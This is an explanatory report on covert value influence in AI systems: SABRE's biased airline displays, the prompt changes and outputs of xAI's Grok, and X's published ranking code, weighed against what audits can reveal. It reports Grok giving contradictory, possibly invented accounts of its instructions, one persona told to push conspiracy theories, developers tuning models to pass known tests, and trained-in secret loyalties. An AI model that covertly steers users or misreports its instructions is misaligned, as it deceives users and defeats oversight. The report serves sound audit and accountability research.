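# Source code disclosure and independent audit of AI systems for covert value influence

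## Covert value influence and what a reviewer can inspect

Covert value influence is a deliberate design choice, undisclosed to the people it affects, that steers an AI system's outputs towards certain values or interests. The system may be a chatbot, a search engine or the program that orders a social media feed. Two common proposals are for the developer to publish the material used to build the system, including the source code (the instructions that programmers write), or to let outside reviewers examine that material and report on it. How much either remedy reveals depends on which part of the system produces the influence and what reviewers can examine.

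Covert value influence has to meet three conditions. First, somebody chose it, whether an engineer, a manager or a government with power over the company. Second, it changes the system's outputs to favour a value or a principal (the person, company or state whose interests the system serves). Third, the people who use the system, or whom its outputs concern, do not know about it.

These conditions exclude several cases that can look similar. A chatbot that a church offers as a religious adviser steers its users on purpose, but openly. Bias can also arise by accident. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how some YouTube uploaders in 2012 marked videos with suggestive thumbnails as "responses" to popular clips on current affairs, so that the site's recommender would show them next. The recommender could then link political news to breasts, although its designers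 did not intend this. Finally, a system can learn an objective in training that no developer wanted. For example, a model trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them.

Deliberate and accidental bias are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a chatbot treats one party's politicians more gently than another's, its developer may have intended that, or the bias may have come from its training text. The difference matters for an audit because a developer has some reason to help the auditor find an accidental bias, but strong reason not to help find one it planted.

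### The SABRE reservation system

The best-documented early case comes from air travel. In 1960, American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system it had developed with IBM. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using SABRE terminals to book seats on most airlines. American's employees learned that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it was not the best match. A group inside the company working on "screen science" found that it could favour American by choosing display criteria that suited the airline's own flights.

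The federal appeals court ruling *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (Seventh Circuit, 1985) explains the practice with a hypothetical case from United's system, which competed with American's. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. The system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, sorting it as if it left at 12:30, so United's flight appears first. The screen had room for only eight flights, so such methods could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing a button. The advantage on any one booking was small, but the court thought it was large enough to bring the systems' owners millions of dollars. Agencies accounting for 43 percent of the trade's revenue used American's system.

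Travel agents and competitors noticed that American Airlines flights often came first in SABRE, the airline's reservation system, even when they were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Rival airlines then compiled data from SABRE's search results. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, counts this among the earliest known AI audits. Complaints reached Congress, and at its request the Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, began investigating in 1982. Unlike the rival airlines, the Board could demand internal documents. It ordered United to hand over documents on practically all aspects of its reservation system, and United went to court to block the order, as the federal judge Gesell (1983) recorded in *United Airlines, Inc. v. McKinnon*.

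The Board issued its final rule in July 1984. The rule took effect that November and required unbiased displays, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sandvig and colleagues note that the rule also required each system to disclose its current ranking criteria, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications to anyone who asked.

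Intent is usually the hardest part of a bias for investigators to prove, but in this case American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created the system. (He gave this testimony before Congress according to Sandvig and colleagues, but before the Board in 1983 according to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of a book on the subject.) The GAO also concluded that biased screens caused agents to book more passengers on the owners' flights, though it found the data too thin to estimate the extra revenue.

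It is less clear whether the bias was undisclosed. The screen showed the true departure times, and the Seventh Circuit thought that a moderately alert agent would not be fooled about which flight was more convenient. But the screen did not show the penalty, and passengers booking by telephone saw neither the times nor the penalty. SABRE therefore meets all three conditions, more plainly for passengers than for agents. The current US Code of Federal Regulations requires a system that ranks flights by carrier identity to state at the top of every results display that the order is not neutral, so a compliant system's preference is no longer covert.

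The dispute continued after the 1984 rules. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Delta's charge that American had found a new way to bias SABRE, through a criterion based on elapsed time. Delta said American's competitors could lose as much as $120 million a year, assuming one diverted $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 terminals. This is a competitor's allegation with an illustrative figure, so it proves little about what American did, but it does expose a gap in disclosure as a remedy. An airline may choose a criterion that looks neutral, such as journey time or nonstop service, because its own flights score well on it. Someone who reads the published criteria learns the criterion and its weight, but the reason for choosing it is in memos and meetings.

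### Where values can enter

Programmers wrote SABRE's preferences into its rules. Sandvig and colleagues give a later example of what appeared to be hard-coded rules, which the researcher Benjamin Edelman found in 2010 and which put Google's own services, such as Google Health, at the top of some search results. A reviewer with the code could have found such a rule directly. The same reviewer would find far less in the code of most current AI systems, because it describes how the system learns, and the system's behaviour results from that learning.

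A toy case shows the difference. Suppose a news program ranks articles by the formula

score = a × recency + b × popularity + c × favoured source

The code contains the formula, but if the program loads a, b and c from a separate file, the reader cannot tell whether c is 0, so that the source makes no difference, or 5, so that the favoured source may lead every list. In machine learning, the training code sets these numbers, called weights, by comparing the system's output with an example, adjusting each weight to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A large language model has billions of weights, and unlike c, a single weight seldom has a meaning that a person could read off. Two chatbots with opposite politics could share every line of source code and differ only in their training data.

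Chatbots and feeds also have other parts, which a developer can alter without training anything. The table sets out the main places.

| Place | How a value gets in | What the source code shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer selects, removes or writes examples that favour a view | Scripts that load and filter the data | The examples themselves, and any selection before loading |
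| Reward and training code | Training rewards the answers that human raters or a grading model prefer | The reward formula and the order of training stages | The raters' judgements and instructions, and the grading model's weights |
| Weights | Training stores its cumulative effect here | The model's architecture, that is, how many weights there are and how they connect | Their values, and so the learned behaviour |
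| System prompt | The operator puts instructions ahead of the user's message | The text, if it sits in the code; otherwise only the step that inserts it | Text in a separate store, and later edits |
| Retrieval and tools | The operator limits or orders the documents that the model consults | Search calls and lists of permitted sources | The contents of the index, and ranking inside an outside search service |
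| Output filters | A filter blocks or rewrites answers on chosen subjects | Word lists and fixed rules | What a trained filter has learned to block |
| Ranking settings | The operator gives some authors, topics or products more weight | The scoring formula | Values that the program loads while running |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to check, because it is written in ordinary language, but it is also the easiest to change after a review. Weights are the hardest to check, because they can contain a secret loyalty that does not appear anywhere in the code. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed and deliberately caused tendency to advance one principal's interests, and researchers have trained such loyalties into test models.

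Before today's chatbots existed, Sandvig and colleagues wrote that nobody should expect to find a line in a disclosed algorithm that checks a person's race and then discriminates. Even an ordinary statistical formula with many variables is virtually impossible to predict without plugging in actual values. After Reddit, a discussion site, published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did, and some of them ran data through it to see the results. On this view, harmful behaviour can come from the combination of an algorithm and its data, so a reviewer has to study the two together.

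### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which is roughly the access the rival airlines had. The most useful black-box test for covert influence is the matched control, a comparison that changes only the suspected factor. For example, the auditor asks the same question about two politicians, changing only the name, and repeats this over many questions. This can establish whether the system treats the two differently on the questions tested, but not what it does on other questions. A finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase, for instance, may never come up in the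 test.

White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it handles an input) and the ability to retrain the model. The auditor can then examine what distinctions the model draws internally and what dormant behaviour a little extra training brings out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Suppose an auditor is concerned that a model will answer differently once a user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of sample answers.

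A successful classifier shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model acts on it. A poor classifier may fail even if the information is there, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

Grey-box access lies between the two. Auditors get some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. In one variant, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

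Outside-the-box access covers the source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results that surround a model. White-box access covers only the model itself, so an auditor who has it in full may never have seen the code that trained the model. Evidence of intention is most likely to be found in the surrounding material. Training data and methods can help an auditor trace a problem to a deliberate choice, documents can show why the developer chose one design over another, and internal reports can show what the developer did when its staff found a fault.

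Whatever their level of access, reviewers can show that an influence is undisclosed only by comparing their findings with what the developer told its users.

### Google's claim and the reply

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told the EU in a submission that "there will always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the submission, call the claim unsubstantiated.

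Their paper identifies several problems with testing only inputs and outputs. The auditor's choice of questions biases the result, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately. If a filter sits between the model and the user, the auditor sees only what passes through it. When a test does find a fault, it reveals little about the cause. These problems matter more when a developer has something to hide than when it is merely careless, because only the former has a motive to prepare for the test.

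Google's claim is partly true. It concerned performance, and an auditor learns more about a trained system's performance by running it than by reading its code. Sandvig and colleagues, who had no product to defend, had reached a similar view seven years earlier. They thought code audits alone were unlikely to work and preferred to recruit large numbers of people to test platforms from outside. But Google was wrong to treat the two methods as alternatives, because an auditor with the code can also send queries and can use the code to design better ones. More importantly, Google left out everything else an auditor might ask for, above all the weights and the training data. Casper and colleagues also have an interest here, since three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their paper surveys existing methods and does not test how auditors with different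 levels of access compare, but its specific points about what queries cannot reveal do not depend on such a test.

The EU did not adopt Google's position. Under Article 92(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces and further technical means "including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports broad access, reported in April that a draft implementing rule listed model weights and hosting infrastructure among those means.

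### Public disclosure and confidential audit

The SABRE rules let anyone who asked see the ranking criteria, while the Board's order to United required the airline to give documents to a regulator. AI policy often calls both kinds of access transparency. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines a system as transparent if information about it is available, and as auditable if somebody can evaluate it systematically and independently against a standard, whether or not it is transparent to everyone else.

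Publication lets anyone check the system, including people with expertise or suspicions the developer never thought of, so nobody needs to trust a chosen reviewer. But publication also helps people who want to game the system. Reddit favoured openness but still withheld the part of its code that protected voting from spambots. Publishing the weights of a commercial model gives away the product, and publishing training data can expose private or copyrighted material.

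A confidential audit avoids much of this. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes placing algorithms in escrow with expert third parties. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, or secure rooms on the developer's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. But the public sees only the audit's conclusion and has to take the evidence on trust, so a weak audit may do harm by giving a system credibility it hasn't earned. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, even when the findings depend on confidential information.

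That trust depends on the reviewer's independence. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible, partly because each company runs them in its own way and partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company. Hiring an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because a firm that did not build the system is still not independent if it needs the developer's goodwill for its next contract, continued access or permission to publish. In US financial auditing, Title II of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on auditor independence, and the company under audit has to hand over its records. AI auditors have mostly had to choose between independence and access. They can work from outside without the company's consent, as Penn Engineering's interview with Metaxa describes, but then they see only outputs. Or they can negotiate with the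 company for a closer look, on terms that it may refuse. The rival airlines were independent of American in this sense, though they had a stake in the outcome. They could collect search results, but only a regulator with legal powers could demand the documents.

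## Grok: published instructions and behaviour they did not explain

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. People can use it on its own website or on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public to anyone who tags it. Twice in the first half of 2025, somebody added a political instruction to Grok's system prompt without announcing it. After the second time, xAI began publishing its prompts, so outsiders could compare them with Grok's behaviour. That July, Grok twice behaved in ways that the published prompts did not explain.

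### The February instruction

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to leave out sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an unnamed employee, formerly of OpenAI, for changing the prompt without approval, according to The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump 'spread misinformation'*. xAI then removed the instruction. The company had not tried to hide the text. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," Babuschkin wrote in a since-deleted post, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025).

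The instruction meets the three conditions of covert influence. Somebody wrote it on purpose, it protected two particular men, and xAI did not announce it. The employee may have acted alone, but the first condition requires only that an engineer chose to write it. The third condition is less clearly met, because users could read the line by asking Grok for its prompt, though few people who ask a chatbot about the news would think to do so.

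Removing the line did not bring back Grok's earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still did not repeat its former criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. A routine model update or different search results could also have caused the change, and outsiders could not tell which was responsible. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

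### The May change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours the bot answered unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a narrative that Musk has often promoted. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary and another about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder, and CNBC reproduced it.

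Grok also gave contradictory explanations when asked. It told CNBC that no one had programmed it to promote the idea. In other replies it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real, and it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as their wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust this text, because all chatbots make things up. Grok's behaviour was better evidence than its explanations, and two computer scientists cited by Platformer pointed to the system prompt, because editing it is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly and with no regard for side effects.

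More than a day later, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not include the wording of the instruction or the name of whoever had added it.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports three promises by xAI. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since whoever made the May change had bypassed the existing process. It would also set up a team to monitor around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. The review and monitoring happen inside xAI, so outsiders can inspect only the published prompts.

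### What the published prompts contained

The first files covered the Grok 3 assistant, the bot on X, the search feature DeepSearch and Grok Explain, another feature on X. Most of the text is technical, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no evidence in it of influence on content. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* picked out a line describing Grok as "extremely skeptical".

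That line mentions no party or cause, but instructions like it can still affect political answers. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested this might be an unintended side effect of the previous day's change, which reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the two were connected. Someone who reads "extremely skeptical" in a prompt cannot tell which subjects the model will be sceptical about.

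The files are also templates, with parts that the program switches on or off. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese translation of the May files, shows that the Grok 3 prompt includes the line about searching the web only if search is enabled, and the lines about remembering earlier conversations only if memory is enabled. Readers of the file can therefore see the possible instructions, but not which ones xAI's servers send in a given conversation.

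GitHub also keeps earlier versions of each file, with the date of every change and the lines added or removed. Readers can see when an instruction appeared, check whether Grok's answers shifted afterwards, and rerun the old prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of this kind. New York Times reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had published for different periods. This is close to a matched control, because if the underlying model stays the same, a change in the answers must come from the prompt or from chance.

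FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. Musk presumably did not want this leftward shift, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke". The Decoder adds that a business version without the public prompt gave more neutral answers, which again suggests that the prompt had an effect.

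In one case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk publicly posted that he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", which matches his own view (WUSF, 2025). This is the clearest sign in the Grok episodes of a principal ordering a particular answer, but the evidence for it is Musk's own post. A prompt history shows that a line changed and when, but not who wanted the change.

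### The July posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the public prompt again, instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if the evidence for them was good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that by 8 July users were accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right and citing the line about the media. Publication worked here as xAI had said it would, because users could object to a specific sentence within days.

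On the same day, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. The episode lasted 16 hours. The new line about politically incorrect claims was an obvious possible cause, and Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the posts came after it.

xAI's apology gave a different cause. An update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had made the bot take in "a set of deprecated instructions", according to the statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). One of these told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for that sentence in the history of the published prompts and found that it had never been there.

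Anyone who consulted the repository on 8 July would have found a plausible cause of Grok's behaviour but not the instructions that xAI later blamed. Both may have contributed, and nobody outside the company could check its account. xAI called the instructions it blamed deprecated, so they may have been older than the repository, which began in May. In that case, the repository's history could accurately record the prompt files but not what the bot received, because other code had put the old text back. xAI said it had removed that code and promised to publish the new prompt.

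### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 a few days after the antisemitic posts. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. While Grok worked, a caption appeared on the screen: "Considering Elon Musk's views". It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and then answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*. By Howard's count, 54 of these 64 sources were about Musk.

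Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt with an ordinary paid account. Users can expand a log of Grok's reasoning and searches, and his contained the query "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The logged reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the query records a search that took place. Testers saw similar searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that a question about the best type of mango produced none.

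Grok did not always look up Musk's views. When another user asked the same question about Israel and Palestine, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Willison then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok ran five searches and, despite the request for one word, gave a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides. This suggests that Grok looked up Musk's opinion because it was asked for its own, but a single run of each question is weak evidence when the same question can give different results.

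Willison asked Grok for its system prompt. The text it supplied contained no instruction to consult Musk, which would have been the simplest explanation for the behaviour. It included an instruction to seek sources representing all parties on controversial questions, and its instructions for the search tool did not mention Musk either. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so often consulted Musk's views when a user asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended.

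xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When a user asks what it thinks, the company said, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion and then looks for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt and published the change. A new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone who reads such a line in the repository can also infer what the model did before xAI added it.

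The searches do not meet the first of the three conditions, because there is no evidence that anyone chose to have Grok make them. An independent tester proposed an innocent explanation before xAI did, but xAI had an interest in that explanation, and outsiders could not check whether Grok's training had rewarded agreement with Musk. The second condition probably holds, since xAI said that the model was trying to match the company's views, although it is unknown how often this changed an answer. On the third condition, xAI had not told users that Grok looked up its owner's views, but anyone who opened the log could see the searches.

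The log was more useful here than the published prompt. Without the log, testers would have seen only a one-word answer and a prompt that asked for balanced sources, and would have had little reason to suspect that Musk's posts had influenced the answer.

### What readers of a prompt cannot confirm

The prompt published on GitHub does not prove that xAI's servers use the same text. Users can ask Grok to recite its prompt and compare the answer with the published version, but the recitation may be incomplete or invented. Some other systems offer technical proof of what is running, which a later section covers.

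An episode with Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, shows how uncertain it is to check a model's prompt by asking the model for it. An anonymous user asked for the prompt, and Grok replied that it could not show it. Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault caused by formatting tags in the prompt. When the model did seem to reveal its prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and repeated it. He concluded that it was impossible to tell for sure.

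The published prompts can also lag behind the live system. In July 2025 xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

Other prompts were missing from the repository. Grok's website accidentally exposed the instructions for its "personas", characters that a user can talk to. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, one persona was explicitly told to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the idea that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) does not mention personas in its list of what the repository contained that November: prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and Grok Explain, and text that xAI inserts before queries from outside programmers.

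Even a complete and current set of prompts would not show how the model was trained. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underlying the chatbot (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)). He expected the next model to be much better. If xAI changes Grok's politics by training a new model, the change may not appear in the prompt files.

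### The repository in 2026 and other companies' prompts

The repository seems to have fallen behind by 2026. On 31 May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, dated the last change to six months earlier, around the end of November 2025. In April, *System Prompts Leaks*, an outside collection of leaked prompts, already had an entry for Grok 4.2, which it described as xAI's latest. Leaked prompts are hard to verify, and a company can leave a prompt unchanged for six months, but a new model probably came with new instructions. It is unclear whether xAI has updated the files since May, so in late 2026 they are safer to use as a record of Grok's instructions in 2025 than as a guide to its current ones.

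xAI turned to publication again in July 2026, this time with source code. Users had discovered that its programming tool, Grok Build, uploaded all the files in a directory to xAI's cloud servers, and one of them reported that these included password databases. The company disabled the uploads and published about 844,530 lines of code, as The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports. Disclosure suits this kind of fault better than it suits a leaning learned in training, because programmers have to write an upload function and a reader can look for it. Remnants of it are still in the published code.

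Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, started publishing prompts earlier, in August 2024. It releases those for Claude's website and mobile apps and has committed to logging changes. The Future of Life Institute found prompts for five Claude models in November 2025. The published prompts do not apply to programmers who reach Claude through its API, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model, a gap that Willison had reported. This is a serious omission for detecting covert influence, because instructions in a search tool's description could favour some sources over others.

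The same comparison found no disclosed prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to include the system prompt in a Model Report, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. They send that report to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see a prompt that the public does not.

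## X's feed: published ranking code and a refused inspection

Musk's social network X also uses AI to choose what its users read. Its default feed, For You, picks a few dozen posts for each visit from about 500 million posted each day, according to the company's 2023 count, so even a slight preference in the ranking can reach a great many people. The company published ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and three more times in 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has done this. But X refused when French investigators asked in 2025 to examine the running system.

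### The 2023 release

Twitter published its ranking code on GitHub on 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company. For each user, the program collected candidate tweets, and a machine-learning model called the heavy ranker estimated how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one. The program then sorted the tweets by a score calculated from those estimates. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that most large platforms use a similar design.

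Citing users' safety and privacy, Twitter chose "not to release training data or model weights", according to the announcement reproduced in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*. These largely determine how the system ranks tweets. Without them, outsiders could not run the ranker on a real tweet or find out why it had recommended that tweet to one person and not to another. Engineers could practice by using the published code to train their own model on simulated data, but they would learn little about Twitter's ranker that way.

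Twitter also withheld the code for training the classifiers that detect most kinds of rule violation, fearing that people would use it to avoid being caught. Narayanan thought this a significant omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts that they might once have deleted, without telling the author.

The most informative item was a formula:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

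Each p is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take a particular action on this tweet, such as liking it. Each w is a number that company employees set to express how much that action should count. Calling these numbers "scoring weights" distinguishes them from the weights discussed so far, which are learned in training and are better called "model weights".

Twitter adjusted the scoring weights often, so it kept them outside the code and had to publish them separately. In the main code, each weight defaulted to 0.0, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent guide. With that code alone, the formula would have given every tweet the same score.

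The documented values were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. A report to the moderators counted roughly −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter's walkthrough of the later code. The table applies four of these weights, with invented probabilities, to two imaginary posts, a holiday photo and a political jibe.

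| Action | Scoring weight (2023) | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Repost | 1 | 3% | 0.030 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.1845 |
| Score | | | 0.265 | | 0.4055 |

The jibe ranks higher, although this user is less than a third as likely to like it and might even report it. The formula has no term for politics. The jibe scores higher because Twitter gave replies a high weight and people tend to reply to what annoys them.

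Press accounts often got these numbers wrong. On the day of the release, Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, posted that a reply was worth 27 retweets. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, repeated the figure in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, as did Engadget three years later. With the documented values, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. Allen may have been right when he wrote, since Narayanan records that Twitter soon revised the file, so any quoted weight needs a date. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* describes another early set of numbers, which put likes above retweets and which Twitter disowned as left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive.

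The ratios apply to predictions about how a single reader will react, not to counts of past reactions, so a tweet with one reply does not outrank one with 26 likes.

### The subscriber boost and the labels

The code also gave tweets from subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service, a boost that Twitter had not announced, multiplying their scores by between two and four. The Blue web page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but did not mention their ordinary tweets. Until the release, the boost met all three conditions of covert influence: Twitter chose it, it favoured the company's paying customers and so its revenue, and people reading the feed did not know about it.

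The size of the effect was still unknown. Narayanan warned that the multiplier did not mean a subscriber's audience doubled or quadrupled. A higher score puts a tweet in front of more people, their reactions affect who sees it next, and the result differs between users and tweets. Only Twitter could have measured the effect, by giving the boost to some accounts and withholding it from others.

Readers of the code also found labels that recorded whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, to check whether a change to the system favoured one group. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that they should not be there, and the company deleted them from the public code.

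As far as outsiders could see, Twitter used the labels for counting and not for scoring, which fits the engineers' account. But a company that measures its owner's reach after every change can protect that reach without writing a rule in his favour, by dropping the changes that reduce it. Nobody could tell from the code whether Twitter did this.

In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer, citing sources inside the company, reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's. Readers of the ranking code Twitter released six weeks later found a label for Musk but no such multiplier. The engineers may have removed it by then, or Twitter may have left it out of the release.

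### The January 2026 release

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and then again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the code appeared on 20 January. The first update listed in the repository's README, or introductory file, is dated 15 May.

In that file, X (2026) describes a system with two sources of posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix also does the ranking. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a model xAI had released openly. Phoenix takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares rather than a written prompt to the Grok chatbot, so the Grok prompts that xAI publishes do not affect it.

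For each candidate post, Phoenix estimates the probabilities of 15 actions, from liking the post to reporting it. A separate step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with negative weights for actions such as blocking, muting and reporting. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the earlier version simply counted likes, shares and replies. The larger change is in the inputs to the predictions. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of the hand-written rules.

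This leaves engineers fewer places to write in a preference by hand and moves more of the decisions into the model weights. If X wanted Phoenix to favour one author, it could select training examples in which people respond well to him, and the published code would look the same. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions are moving beyond what even the engineers who run these systems understand.

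X withheld the scoring weights "for security reasons" and did not publish the training data or, at first, any trained model. Without the scoring weights, a reader knows that replies count for a post and reports count against it, but cannot work out which of two posts ranks higher. Without the model, the reader has no probabilities to put into the formula. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," Lazzaroni said. Without the training data, an auditor who found that Phoenix predicted more engagement for one party's posts could not tell whether users had really reacted that way or X had filtered the examples.

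Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University said the training data was among the things he would most want to see, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do. Narayanan made a stronger case for the importance of training data in 2023, saying that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Thickstun called both releases "redacted" and objected that they create a pretence of transparency, because people assume somebody could use the code for oversight.

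### A small model in May, scoring weights in August

The May update partly answered Lazzaroni's complaint. X added a small trained version of Phoenix, in an archive of about three gigabytes, and a script that finds and ranks posts. The small model has two layers and represents each item as a list of 256 numbers. A researcher can give it an invented history and see which posts it ranks highest, and can run matched controls by swapping one author for another.

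Such tests show how the small model behaves, but X's users see what the full model chooses, and the full model may have learned different things. A preference that X had trained into the full model might not appear in a version prepared for publication. The scoring weights were also still missing in May.

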